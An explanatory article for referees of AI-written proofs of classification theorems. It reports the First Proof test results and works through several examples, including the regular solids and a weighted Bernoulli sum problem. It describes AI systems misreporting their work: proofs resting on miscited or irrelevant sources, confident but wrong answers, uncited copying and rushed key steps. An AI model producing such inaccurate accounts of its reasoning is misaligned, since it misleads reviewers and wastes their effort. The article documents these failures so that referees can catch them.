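# Reviewing AI-written proofs of classification theorems

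## Classification claims, uniform bounds and AI-written proofs

A classification theorem is a statement that a certain list contains every mathematical object of some kind. One of the oldest, at the end of Euclid's *Elements*, is that there are exactly five regular convex polyhedra, the solids whose faces are identical regular polygons with the same number of them at every corner. One of the largest is the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. Its list consists of three broad infinite classes and 26 exceptions. About a hundred authors contributed to the proof that this list is complete, which fills tens of thousands of journal pages, mostly published between 1955 and 2004.

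AI systems now write proofs of such statements. These proofs are often long and fluent, but they sometimes cover less than the full statement. A proof may omit a case, treat a bound that depends on the object as one bound for all objects, or base its hardest step on a theorem that nobody has proved. Spotting these faults takes a few ideas from logic and mathematical practice, and school algebra is enough to explain most of these ideas.

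### The parts of a classification claim

A classification claim is a statement that a given list consists of exactly the objects, or parameter values, with a stated property. It has two parts, which need separate proofs. Realisation means that everything on the list has the property, and completeness means that nothing else does.

If the claim includes a count ("exactly five"), the list must also be free of duplicates, so the author has to define when two objects are the same. If size matters, cubes with edges of 1 cm and 2 cm are different objects, and there are infinitely many regular polyhedra. Euclid's count of five is "up to similarity", meaning that enlarging, turning or reflecting a solid does not make a new one. Duplicates can be hard to see when a list describes its entries in different ways. For example, the 60 rotations of the icosahedron form a simple group that appears three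 times in the list of finite simple groups, once among the alternating groups and twice among the groups "of Lie type". A careful statement of the theorem has to mention such coincidences.

Completeness is usually harder to establish than realisation. An author proves realisation by exhibiting each object and checking it, and a reader can repeat the check. Completeness is a claim about all objects, including ones nobody has thought of, and a reader can't see from the text that one has been forgotten.

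An answer to "for which values of p does this hold?" is also a classification claim, with numbers in place of objects. For example, the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + 1/4^p + … is finite for exactly those real numbers p greater than 1. The realisation half of this claim is that the sum is finite for every p above 1, and the completeness half is that it is infinite for every p of 1 or less. A proof that the sum is finite for p above 1 and infinite for p below 1 does not establish the claim, because it leaves out p = 1.

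### The five regular solids, worked in full

Let a convex polyhedron have V vertices, E edges and F faces. Every face is a regular polygon with p sides, all faces are the same size, and q of them meet at each vertex. Every edge borders two faces, so counting edges face by face gives pF = 2E. Every edge has two ends, so counting them vertex by vertex gives qV = 2E. Euler's formula, which holds for every convex polyhedron, is V − E + F = 2. Substituting V = 2E/q and F = 2E/p and dividing by 2E gives

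1/p + 1/q = 1/2 + 1/E.

Since E is positive, 1/p + 1/q must exceed 1/2. A polygon has at least three sides and at least three faces meet at each corner, so p and q are both at least 3. If both were at least 4, the sum would be at most 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so one of them must be 3. The other, call it r, satisfies 1/r > 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so r is below 6. That leaves five pairs (p, q): (3,3), (4,3), (3,4), (5,3) and (3,5).

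Without the inequality, p and q could be any whole numbers from 3 upwards, and checking pairs one by one could never settle the question. The inequality shows that neither number can exceed 5, which leaves only nine pairs to check by hand. Many completeness proofs likewise use a bound to reduce an infinite search to a finite one, then check the remaining cases.

So far there are five candidates and no solids. For realisation somebody has to produce them, and coordinates will do (φ stands for the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2):

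| (p, q) | Edges | Solid | Vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | 6 | tetrahedron | (1,1,1), (1,−1,−1), (−1,1,−1), (−1,−1,1) |
| (4,3) | 12 | cube | (±1,±1,±1) |
| (3,4) | 12 | octahedron | (±1,0,0), (0,±1,0), (0,0,±1) |
| (5,3) | 30 | dodecahedron | (±1,±1,±1), (0,±1/φ,±φ), (±1/φ,±φ,0), (±φ,0,±1/φ) |
| (3,5) | 30 | icosahedron | (0,±1,±φ), (±1,±φ,0), (±φ,0,±1) |

A table of coordinates is an unproved claim until someone checks it. For the icosahedron, the squared distance from (0,1,φ) to (1,φ,0) is 1 + (φ−1)² + φ², which equals 4 because φ² = φ + 1. The vertex (0,1,φ) has exactly five neighbours at distance 2, and by symmetry so does every other vertex, so the faces are equilateral triangles and five meet at each vertex.

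The argument so far gives five pairs of numbers, but the theorem is about five solids. Showing that two differently shaped polyhedra cannot share a pair such as (3,5) takes a separate proof, which popular accounts tend to omit. Triangles that meet five to a corner can close up into a sphere-like surface in only one pattern, and each of the other four pairs also allows only one. Cauchy proved in 1813 that two convex polyhedra with the same pattern of congruent faces are congruent.

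The word "convex" matters just as much. The great dodecahedron has 30 edges and twelve regular pentagonal faces that pass through one another, with five meeting at each of its twelve vertices. It is as regular as the cube, but its pair, (5,5), violates the inequality. The proof does not apply to it because V − E + F is 12 − 30 + 12 = −6, so Euler's formula in the form above fails. Without "convex", the theorem would be false because the list of five omits this solid and three other regular star polyhedra, although the proof would still be sound for convex polyhedra.

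### Uniform and effective bounds

The bound in the polyhedron proof was useful because it held for all regular convex polyhedra at once. Compare two sentences.

- For every convex polyhedron there is a number C such that the polyhedron has at most C faces.
- There is a number C such that every convex polyhedron has at most C faces.

A uniform bound is one constant that works for every object at once. The statement "there is a constant C such that every convex polyhedron has at most C faces" claims a uniform bound. It is false, because a prism can have arbitrarily many sides, but it becomes true for *regular* convex polyhedra, with C = 20. The statement "for every convex polyhedron there is a constant C such that the polyhedron has at most C faces" is true but uninformative, because a polyhedron has finitely many faces by definition and C can be that number. The two statements differ in the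 order of "for every" and "there is", which logicians call quantifiers. That order determines whether C may change from one polyhedron to another.

In practice the slip is less visible, because the bound for each object can be correct. For each p above 1, the sum 1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + … is smaller than p/(p−1), so each sum has a bound. But the sum is also larger than 1/(p−1), so it is more than 10 at p = 1.1 and more than 100 at p = 1.01, and no single constant bounds it for all p above 1. If p stays at 2 or more, the constant 2 is enough. So a proof that bounds the sum by C and later treats C as fixed while p moves towards 1 is wrong, even though no line of it looks false when read alone.

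A bound is effective if its numerical value can be computed from the proof. A bound can be effective without being uniform, as p/(p−1) is, or uniform without being effective, as in a well-known example from number theory. Gauss knew nine positive whole numbers d, the largest of them 163, for which the number system built from the fractions and √−d has unique factorisation into primes, and he suspected there were no others. In 1934 Heilbronn and Linfoot proved that there could be at most one more. The complete list was therefore finite, and some constant lay above every d on it, but their proof gave no value for that constant. Nobody knew how far to search for a tenth number, and the question stayed open until Baker and Stark proved in the 1960s that there is none.

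### Global claims and load-bearing steps

A global claim covers the whole range of objects, not just part of it, a neighbourhood of one object, or the typical case. The bound of 2 for p ≥ 2 covers only part of a range. Three regular pentagons fit together at a corner because their angles add up to 324°, which leaves room to fold. This is a local fact. The claim that twelve pentagons then close up into a solid, with no gap or overlap, is global, and the corner alone does not prove it.

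Typical cases can also be misleading. A square matrix of complex numbers picked at random is diagonalizable with probability 1, meaning that some change of coordinates makes all its off-diagonal entries zero. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) is not diagonalizable. A theorem about almost all matrices may still be a good theorem, but a classification must include exceptions like this one.

A load-bearing step is a step without which the conclusion does not follow. An author could miscalculate every edge count in the table above and the list of solids would still be correct, but the proof depends on Euler's formula. Which steps are load-bearing varies from proof to proof. Euclid instead used the fact that the face angles at a convex corner add up to less than 360°, which leads to the same inequality. Both proofs use the convexity of the solid in their load-bearing step, and a referee with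 only ten minutes should spend them checking that step.

A result is an overclaim when its statement covers more than the written argument proves. For example, "There are exactly five regular polyhedra" is an overclaim if it is followed only by the calculation with p and q, even though every line of that calculation is correct. The statement omits "convex", and the argument neither constructs the solids nor shows that each pair (p, q) gives only one solid.

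### Referees, harnesses and formal proofs

A referee is an expert in the field who checks a proof and recommends a verdict, normally to a journal editor. Proofs are normally written in prose and leave out whatever the author expects an expert to supply, so referees must also decide which omissions are harmless and which hide a difficulty. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions, also used expert referees. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) told their referees to give correctness the most weight, and also asked about novelty, exposition and the credit given to earlier work.

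Referees could assume that a human author who used the language of a subject well probably understood the subject. AI-written proofs have made that assumption less reliable. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the project's organisers, described the experience in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*: "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!"

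Many of these proofs come from a harness, which is code that repeatedly calls one or more AI models to write, check and revise a proof. A harness may split the problem into steps and send each draft back for correction many times. According to First Proof (2026), the same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. Often one of the models acts as an AI reviewer, which looks for errors in a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose. The harness has therefore probably removed the easy mistakes before a human referee receives the manuscript, leaving those the models missed.

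A formal proof spells out every step in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check each inference. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explained that the kernel, the part of Lean that does the checking, is a small piece of code, which programmers have rewritten in several languages so that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. Formal proofs can be too long for a person to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean.

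The kernel certifies that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that this statement is the theorem in the title. For instance, a few lines of Lean can prove that if p and q are whole numbers of at least 3 and 1/p + 1/q exceeds 1/2, then (p, q) is one of five pairs. The statement does not mention polyhedra, so presenting those lines as a formal proof of Euclid's theorem would be overclaiming, and only a person who read the statement would notice.

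By late 2026 AI systems were producing research manuscripts faster than experts could check them. OpenAI posted 722 on 6 October alone, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). L'Express' *IA : les mathématiciens déjà débordés* reported an objection from Peter Woit, a physicist in Columbia University's mathematics department, that many experts would have to spend months on them even if every proof were right. The writing is part of the difficulty. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* described the AI companies' recent papers as "almost impenetrable to human minds". Earlier in the year hundreds of mathematicians had signed the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. They warned of plausible but unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs,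 and of growing pressure on reviewers, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. In First Proof's October round each AI system had 24 hours for ten problems, and thirty experts then met for two days to grade the results.

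## What expert referees have found in AI-written proofs

First Proof has run its test three times, in February, June and October 2026, with a new batch of ten problems each time. Nobody formally graded the February batch, and the AI companies that took part announced their own totals after consulting experts. In June, 17 of 39 solutions passed, based on the referees' reports. In October, the best system got nine problems right and the weakest got none.

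### The October batch

First Proof ran five systems between 2 and 5 October, with no human input during the runs. The referees did not know which system had produced which text, and they scored correctness, exposition and attribution (the credit given to earlier work) separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two or three referees marked each submission's correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, and that it counted as correct if the average was at least 0.5. A system that submitted nothing scored 0, so a bad answer could score lower than no answer. Two referees could also disagree, one giving 1 and the other 0, and the submission would still count as correct.

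The table combines these scores with the models that First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists for each system.

| System | Main models | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | the model alone | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (no answer to 5) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

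ProofCouncil and MerLean are both harnesses that call GPT-6 Astra. One did better than Astra alone and the other did worse, so a referee who learns which model wrote a manuscript still doesn't know how reliable the manuscript is.

Ten problems are too few to separate the top two systems. ProofCouncil solved three problems that Astra missed, and Astra solved one that ProofCouncil missed, with an average score of 0.67. If the two systems were equally good and each of these four differences were a coin toss, a split of three to one or wider would occur in ten cases out of sixteen. The gap between nine correct answers and none is far too large to explain by chance.

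The price difference is much clearer. The Astra run cost $36 and the ProofCouncil run $1,888, about fifty times as much. First Proof raised the concern that access to computing resources could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

First Proof introduced negative marks to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Siege left five problems unanswered, but only three of the five answers it submitted were correct, a slightly lower rate than Astra's seven out of ten. The comparison is rough with so few answers, but it gives no reason to put more trust in proofs from a system that can decline to answer.

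Humanize was the first system in the test built on an open-weight model, one whose internals are public so that anyone can run it. Its submissions cost about $2,000 in total, and referees found major errors in all of them. They judged it generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Authors who use such systems will therefore keep submitting proofs with the kinds of errors that the leading models made months earlier, so the June reports, which describe those errors in detail, remain useful.

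Even the correct October proofs were often hard to use. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition, although nine of the ten were mathematically correct. Poor writing from one of these systems is therefore only weak evidence that the mathematics is wrong.

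### The June batch

According to Nature, the June batch was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Abouzaid and colleagues asked mathematicians for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. Another expert checked each human solution before the test. The contributors also tried their problems on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another at its contributor's request, because an AI search had found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. None of these public models solved any of the ten remaining problems.

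The organisers had removed questions that were easy for AI systems, which lowers the pass rate. But a person had already found a short proof for every question, which is not true of most open problems. So the 44% pass rate for the June solutions is not an estimate of the share of AI-written proofs submitted to a journal that are correct.

Four systems took part: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, and harnesses from teams at ETH Zürich and Aarhus (ProofCouncil), UCLA (Moonshot) and Princeton (Momus). Each had 24 hours and one attempt, and each solution could be up to 12 pages long. The organisers gave the solutions random animal names, such as "Ocelot" or "Badger". They recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, and assigned two or three to each solution, depending on how intricate it looked.

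The referees chose among four grades:

- essentially flawless, if they had only stylistic objections;
- minor revisions, for a few errors that are easy to correct;
- major revisions, for a flaw that takes significant work to repair;
- reject, if the strategy could not clearly be saved.

The editors then read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict. In the table, "passed" covers the first two grades.

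| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |
| Total | 17 | 3 | 19 | $9,116 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because server errors at OpenAI prevented it from answering problem 6. The editors found it plausible that it would otherwise have earned the top grade there, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, its main base model, did. This explains why published accounts of its result differ. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best system at "six or seven" out of ten. First Proof later described ProofCouncil's October result of nine as two more than in the previous batch, which implies seven, although the verdicts show six.

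Momus's developers also reported that at least four calls showed signs of a fault that had corrupted the runs, so its nine rejections probably understate what the design could do.

The UCLA harness, which adds drafting and checking to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, passed the same five problems as the model alone, at 41 times the cost. Its attempt at problem 8 was more promising than the base model's, but its attempt at problem 10 was worse. ProofCouncil improved on the same base model by two problems and lost one to the server errors. A proof therefore still needs refereeing, even if it comes with a long record of automated checking.

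A pass in this test also means less than acceptance by a journal. Of the 17 passing solutions, five were essentially flawless and 12 needed minor revisions. The organisers told referees to grade any correct and comprehensible solution at minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations. For problem 2, ProofCouncil adapted parts of a published paper by Richard Schwartz almost line by line, down to the labels in the argument, without citing it. The editors wrote that a journal would probably have rejected a human author immediately for this, but the solution passed because it was correct. The UCLA solution to problem 7 also passed, although its referees agreed that it was not fit to publish.

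### Detail in the wrong places

The referees repeatedly found proofs that treated routine parts in great detail and rushed through the hardest step. Even some solutions that passed did this, including one that explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. All four solutions to problem 7 explained standard facts at greater length than an expert needs, while some of the less standard arguments lacked that detail.

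The same habit invalidated the proof for problem 8. A matroid is a combinatorial structure that generalizes linear independence of vectors. Its "flats" correspond to subspaces and are ordered by inclusion. Suppose a pairing of the flats reverses this order, so that whenever F lies inside G, the partner of G lies inside the partner of F. The problem asked whether such a pairing always extends to a larger ordered collection of geometric objects called tropical linear spaces.

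Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who contributed the problem, had divided the proof into three steps before the test: realise that the answer is yes, construct the extended pairing, and verify that it always sends objects of the required kind to objects of the required kind. They gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of managing the first two steps and a 40–50% chance of a clear and correct verification. The last step is essential because, without it, the formula might produce something outside the collection.

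No system passed:

- ProofCouncil presented the main fact it needed as known and gave two references. One proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, spent a lot of time on ways to prove it, and concluded that a proof would take substantial work.
- The UCLA harness produced useful ideas, but two of its lemmas had major gaps or explanations that nobody could follow. It received the only "major revisions" on this problem.
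- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote a lucid text that spent a long time on easy material. At the crucial step it gave one vague paragraph, an appeal to standard arguments, and citations of important works that had no bearing on the claim.
- Momus tried to prove that the answer is no.

The ChatGPT solution is the most instructive for a referee, because its clear writing would have made it seem sound. Much of its length went into things that were never in doubt. The length of a step was a poor guide to its difficulty, so a referee has to work out where the difficulty lies before judging whether the proof deals with it.

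Problem 10 was about von Neumann algebras, which are infinite-dimensional analogues of matrix algebras. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had a coherent strategy, but for the main technical result it cited a paper without explaining how the paper applied. One referee placed the solution between major revisions and rejection, because the approach works but needs significant further argument. ProofCouncil's solution also had the right approach, but a referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite it. A verdict of "major revisions" on an AI-written proof can therefore mean that people still have to do a large part of the research.

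The proofs often relied on false or irrelevant citations to get past their hardest step. In at least seven of the 19 rejected solutions, according to the editors' summaries, a central claim or definition rested on a source that did not support it. In one of these, a solution to problem 4, the theorem supposedly quoted from an earlier paper by the problem's author was essentially the statement to be proved. Such errors are hard to catch without knowing the literature. The editors noted that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the misquoted result in one confident solution to problem 5.

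Other failures were easier to see. Two solutions argued for the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. One proved a weaker theorem than the one in the problem, and another worked through an easy case and then used an unjustified claim to reach the conclusion. Five of the 19 rejected texts contained an admission that they were incomplete, although one of these then continued largely as if the solution were complete. A referee should look for such an admission in the body as well as the introduction, because finding one saves time.

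The experts did not always agree on how serious a gap was. The referees of ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 agreed that the key fact lacked a proof, but debated whether the repair would take enough work to justify rejection rather than major revisions. The verdict on most of the other failures was unanimous.

### Totals without formal refereeing

The February batch shows how uncertain such counts are when nobody organises the refereeing. Anyone could take part, and the organisers didn't supervise the runs. The questions were public for a week, and the community then discussed the answers informally on an online forum.

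The organisers had first tried public models themselves. GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two passed expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. The models' confidence therefore did not indicate which proofs were correct.

OpenAI then entered with a model still in training. Relying on feedback from experts, it gave two totals for solutions with a high chance of being correct, at least five and at least six, which differed over problem 2. The Sociable reported that mathematicians had meanwhile identified a possible hole in at least one of the six. The company's test conditions were also loose. For some problems, people selected the best of a few attempts, and OpenAI staff passed the proofs back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and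 style. Selecting the best attempts makes the success rate higher than a user would see on a first attempt.

Google DeepMind also claimed six correct answers, though not the same six, for Aletheia, its research agent based on Gemini 3 Deep Think. According to *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026), the total is based on the majority opinion of the experts consulted, who were unanimous on every problem except problem 8. These expert judgements are stronger evidence than a company's own reading of a proof, but the company was still reporting the assessment of its own system. In the later batches, the organisers ran the systems and recruited the referees.

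Developers have continued to publish totals that no referee has confirmed. Jiang and colleagues ran their harness, Ansatz, on the June and October problems. For June they recorded ten passes out of ten. Nine were proofs that the harness's own AI reviewer had accepted, and the tenth was a partial answer to problem 3. One of the nine was a proof for problem 4, on which the June referees had found no substantial progress in any submission. For October they recorded nine accepted proofs, on the same nine problems that ProofCouncil had solved.

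These proofs may be correct, but the authors caution that acceptance by a model differs from validation by experts, and that no expert has graded any of the October proofs. They also counted a proof as complete even when it relied on published theorems that it cited, although referees had found in June that proofs often failed at the cited theorems. A referee who reads that a manuscript "passed verification" should therefore ask whether a person or a model verified it, and whether anyone opened the cited papers.

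### Classification claims in the tests

First Proof chose the June problems for balance across fields, regions and difficulty, without regard to the kind of statement. Only one of the ten, problem 3, required finding every parameter value with a given property, and the one solution that passed settled the question for only some values. One problem is too few to show how often AI systems leave gaps in classification proofs.

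The problem that all four systems solved, Problem 7, has an answer that is much easier to check. It asked whether a certain space, built from a string of symbols, is always contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point. It is not, and one counterexample proves this. The mathematicians who posed the problem had spent two or three hours trying to prove a related positive result, then found a counterexample as soon as they looked for one. A referee checking such an answer examines one object, as in the realisation half of a classification claim.

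Unlike ordinary referees, the First Proof referees also had a human solution to every problem, and many of their reports include a comparison of the AI-written proof with it. This made it easy to reject a solution that argued for the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. The referee of a new classification theorem usually has no trusted list to compare with the one in the manuscript.

Jiang and colleagues also applied Ansatz to open problems, and one of its results is a genuine classification claim. Call a sequence of positive integers complete if every sufficiently large integer is a sum of terms at different places in the sequence. The powers of two, 1, 2, 4, 8, …, are complete, but removing any term leaves infinitely many integers that can't be written as such a sum. The Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, … stays complete after the removal of any one term but becomes incomplete after the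 removal of any two. Problem 348 in a catalogue of Paul Erdős's questions is to find the pairs of numbers m < n for which some sequence stays complete after every deletion of m terms and becomes incomplete after every deletion of n terms.

The manuscript's answer is that m can only be 0 or 1, and n can be any larger integer. The two sequences above supply the realisation half, since powers of two give every pair (0, n) and the Fibonacci sequence gives every pair (1, n) with n at least 2. The completeness half has to rule out every m from 2 upwards, for every sequence. The argument is that if a sequence survives every deletion of two terms, then for each larger n it also survives some deletion of n terms, so it cannot become incomplete after *every* such deletion.

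The completeness half of the claim is new only under the weaker definition of completeness, which allows finitely many positive integers not to be sums of terms. Van Doorn had already ruled out m ≥ 2 under the stronger definition, which requires every positive integer to be a sum of terms. Jiang and colleagues cite a formal proof in Lean to support the full result, but they did not independently rebuild it for their paper.

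## Working out what is claimed and what is proved

Before checking a proof, a referee should work out what the manuscript claims. The claim usually appears in the question the author set out to answer, the abstract, the main theorem, and the last line of the proof. A proof can correctly establish its last line even though the abstract claims more.

Comparing the four versions takes minutes, while checking a proof can take days. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that Abouzaid counted "how hard it is to check these solutions" among the main findings of the June test. The simplest way to compare the versions is to write each as one sentence that spells out every "for every" and "there is". The referee then sorts the objects or parameter values by whether the claim about them is proved, refuted, asserted without proof, or left open.

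Problem 3 of the June batch is a good exercise because much of the sorting takes only school arithmetic and the AI systems gave conflicting answers.

### The question as one sentence

The problem comes from a paper by its contributors. Milojević and Sudakov (2026), in *On the Probability a Weighted Bernoulli Sum Exceeds Its Mean*, studied a random sum that one can picture as a set of bets. Somebody divides a stake of 1 among m independent bets, each of which wins with probability p. The weights w₁, …, wₘ are the parts of the stake, so they are non-negative and add up to 1. Let vᵢ be 1 if bet i wins and 0 if it loses (a "Bernoulli(p) variable"). The part of the stake on winning bets is

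X = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ.

X has mean p. The problem is to determine for which p X is at least its mean with probability at least p, that is, Pr[X ≥ p] ≥ p.

The June wording begins "Let w₁, …, wₘ be non-negative real numbers" and ends by asking for the values of p. It never says "for every choice of weights". If the weights were fixed first, the answer would depend on them. With a single bet, for instance, X reaches p with probability exactly p whenever p is above 0, so every p would qualify. The intended sentence is:

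*Find all p from 0 to 1 such that, for every m and every choice of non-negative weights w₁, …, wₘ with sum 1, Pr[X ≥ p] ≥ p.*

Writing the sentence this way also shows what evidence each half of the answer needs. Proving that p belongs on the list takes an argument that covers all weights, while a single set of weights is enough to prove that it doesn't. Completeness is the easier half here, because two examples rule out almost everything above 1/3.

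It also matters whether the inequality is strict. The paper's title uses the word "exceeds", but the formula only requires X to be at least p. If X had to exceed p, then p = 1/2 would fail, because two equal bets exceed 1/2 only when both win, which has probability 1/4.

### The values that fail

With two equal weights and p strictly between 1/2 and 1, X can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, so it reaches p only if both bets win. This happens with probability p², which is less than p. For example, if p = 0.6, then p² = 0.36.

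Now take three equal weights, and let p lie strictly between 1/3 and 1/2. X reaches p only if at least two bets win. Exactly two win with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³, which makes 3p² − 2p³ in total. This falls short of p by

p − (3p² − 2p³) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p),

which is positive for every p between 0 and 1/2. At p = 0.4 the probability is only 0.352.

The endpoints need to be checked separately. At p = 1/2 the shortfall is zero, so the three bets refute nothing there. At p = 1/3 one winning bet is enough, and the probability is 19/27, far above 1/3. Just above 1/3 it drops to about 7/27, or 0.26. A manuscript that gave the refuted range as "1/3 ≤ p < 1/2" would therefore be wrong at p = 1/3.

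### The values that hold

Three values of p take only a few lines to work out. At p = 0, X always reaches 0. At p = 1, every bet wins and X equals 1. At p = 1/2, winning and losing are equally likely, so X and 1 − X have the same distribution. The events X ≥ 1/2 and X ≤ 1/2 are therefore equally likely, and since at least one of them always holds, each has probability at least 1/2.

Milojević and Sudakov credit Alon, Emek, Feldman and Tennenholtz with a neat argument that covers every p of the form 1/n. Each weight is placed at random in one of n boxes. A given weight lands in a given box with probability 1/n, so the total in that box has the same distribution as X at p = 1/n. The box totals sum to 1, so at least one box holds 1/n or more. Since the boxes are interchangeable, each holds at least 1/n with probability at least 1/n, which proves the inequality for p = 1/n.

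When p = k/n, the total weight in k boxes behaves like X. It is therefore enough to show that, however the weights are distributed, at least a fraction k/n of all sets of k boxes have a total weight of at least k/n.

The case p = 2/7 is small enough to do by hand. Seven boxes form 21 pairs, so six pairs must hold 2/7 or more. Call the contents y₁ to y₇, from largest to smallest, and suppose that y₁ + y₇, y₂ + y₅ and y₃ + y₄ were all below 2/7. Then y₆ would be more than 1 − 6/7 = 1/7. But y₃ and y₄ are at least as large as y₆, so their sum would be above 2/7, a contradiction. At least one of the three sums is therefore 2/7 or more, and any of them gives enough pairs:

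- If y₁ + y₇ is large enough, so is the sum of y₁ with each of the other six.
- If y₂ + y₅ is large enough, so are all seven pairs that combine y₁ or y₂ with another of the top five.
- If y₃ + y₄ is large enough, so are all six pairs among the top four.

So 2/7 belongs on the list, although it is not of the form 1/n.

For general k and n, the counting problem leads to a conjecture that Manickam, Miklós and Singhi made in 1988. They conjectured that if n numbers have a non-negative sum and n is at least 4k, then at least a fraction k/n of the k-element subsets also have a non-negative sum. The conjecture applies to the boxes after 1/n is subtracted from the content of each. A full proof would settle every p up to 1/4.

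Only partial results exist. Pokrovskiy proved the conjecture for n above 10⁴⁶k in *A linear bound on the Manickam-Miklós-Singhi Conjecture* (2013), and Milojević and Sudakov deduce that the inequality holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. *A New Quadratic Bound for the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi Conjecture* (2014) requires only n ≥ 8k², which is better for k below 10⁴⁵, but it covers only isolated fractions, not an interval. Reaching an irrational p requires fractions k/n with larger and larger k. Since n/k stays close to 1/p, n eventually falls below 8k². Pokrovskiy's condition depends only on n/k, so it covers every p in its tiny range.

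For p between 1/4 and 1/3, even the full conjecture would not be enough to prove the inequality. Bier and Manickam found lists of numbers with too few non-negative subsets when n/k lies between 3 and about 3.148, that is, when p lies between about 0.318 and 1/3. Milojević and Sudakov therefore formulated a narrower conjecture about lists in which only a few numbers are non-negative and all the negative ones are equal. The boxes produce lists of this kind when there are many more boxes than weights. If this conjecture is true, the inequality holds for every p up to 1/3.

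| Values of p | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0, and 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | proved | one box out of n |
| 2/7, 2/9, 2/11, … | proved | pairs of boxes |
| k/n with n ≥ 8k² | proved | quadratic bound |
| every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ | proved | linear bound |
| 1/3 < p < 1/2 | refuted | three equal weights |
| 1/2 < p < 1 | refuted | two equal weights |
| most other p below 1/3 | open | conjectured to hold |

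### Comparing the places where a claim appears

In their paper, Milojević and Sudakov carefully separate what they conjecture from what they prove. In the abstract, they conjecture the inequality for all p up to 1/3 but announce a proof only for "sufficiently small values of p". The introduction gives the threshold, 10⁻⁴⁶. Their main theorem is conditional: if the narrower conjecture holds whenever n ≥ ck, then the inequality holds for p below 1/c. A reader who missed the "if" and saw only "holds for all p ≤ 1/3" in the second half of that theorem would think the paper proves much more than it does.

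There is also a small mismatch at an endpoint. The first half of the theorem covers p *below* 1/c, while the second half includes p = 1/3 itself. The written proof treats rational p below 1/c and then irrational p, so it omits the endpoint. The omission is harmless because the argument with one box out of n proves the case p = 1/3 without any conjecture, but the referee has to notice the omission to check this.

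Differences in the hypotheses can also be harmless. The June question allows weights of zero and the paper requires positive ones, but a bet with zero weight never affects X.

A paper can also cover the full range but prove a weaker conclusion. Alon and his co-authors proved that Pr[X ≥ p] is at least p(1 − p)/10 for every p from 0 to 1, which is a weaker inequality. An abstract could accurately announce "a lower bound of order p for all p up to 1/2", and a hurried reader could mistake this for the full answer up to 1/2.

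### Four submissions, three answers

Submission A came from ProofCouncil, B from the UCLA harness, C from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, and D from Momus. The next table uses the editors' summaries of the referee reports, which Abouzaid and colleagues published with the June results. It covers only the difficult range, p from 0 to 1/3.

| Text | Proved | Asserted without proof | Left open | Verdict |
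|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milojević and Sudakov | every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and 1/n | nothing | the rest, as a conjecture | (human solution) |
| A | 1/k, and 2/k for k ≥ 6 | nothing noted | the rest | minor revisions |
| B | no substantial part | every p | nothing | reject |
| C | no substantial part | every p | nothing | reject |
| D | 1/k | that every other p above 0 fails | nothing | reject |

Submission A also contains the counterexamples for p above 1/3. The restriction to k ≥ 6 in its second family leaves no gap, because the smaller values of k give 2/5 and 2/3, which the bets above refute, and 2/4 and 2/2, which are 1/2 and 1. Even values of k only repeat fractions of the form 1/n, so the family adds only 2/7, 2/9, 2/11 and so on.

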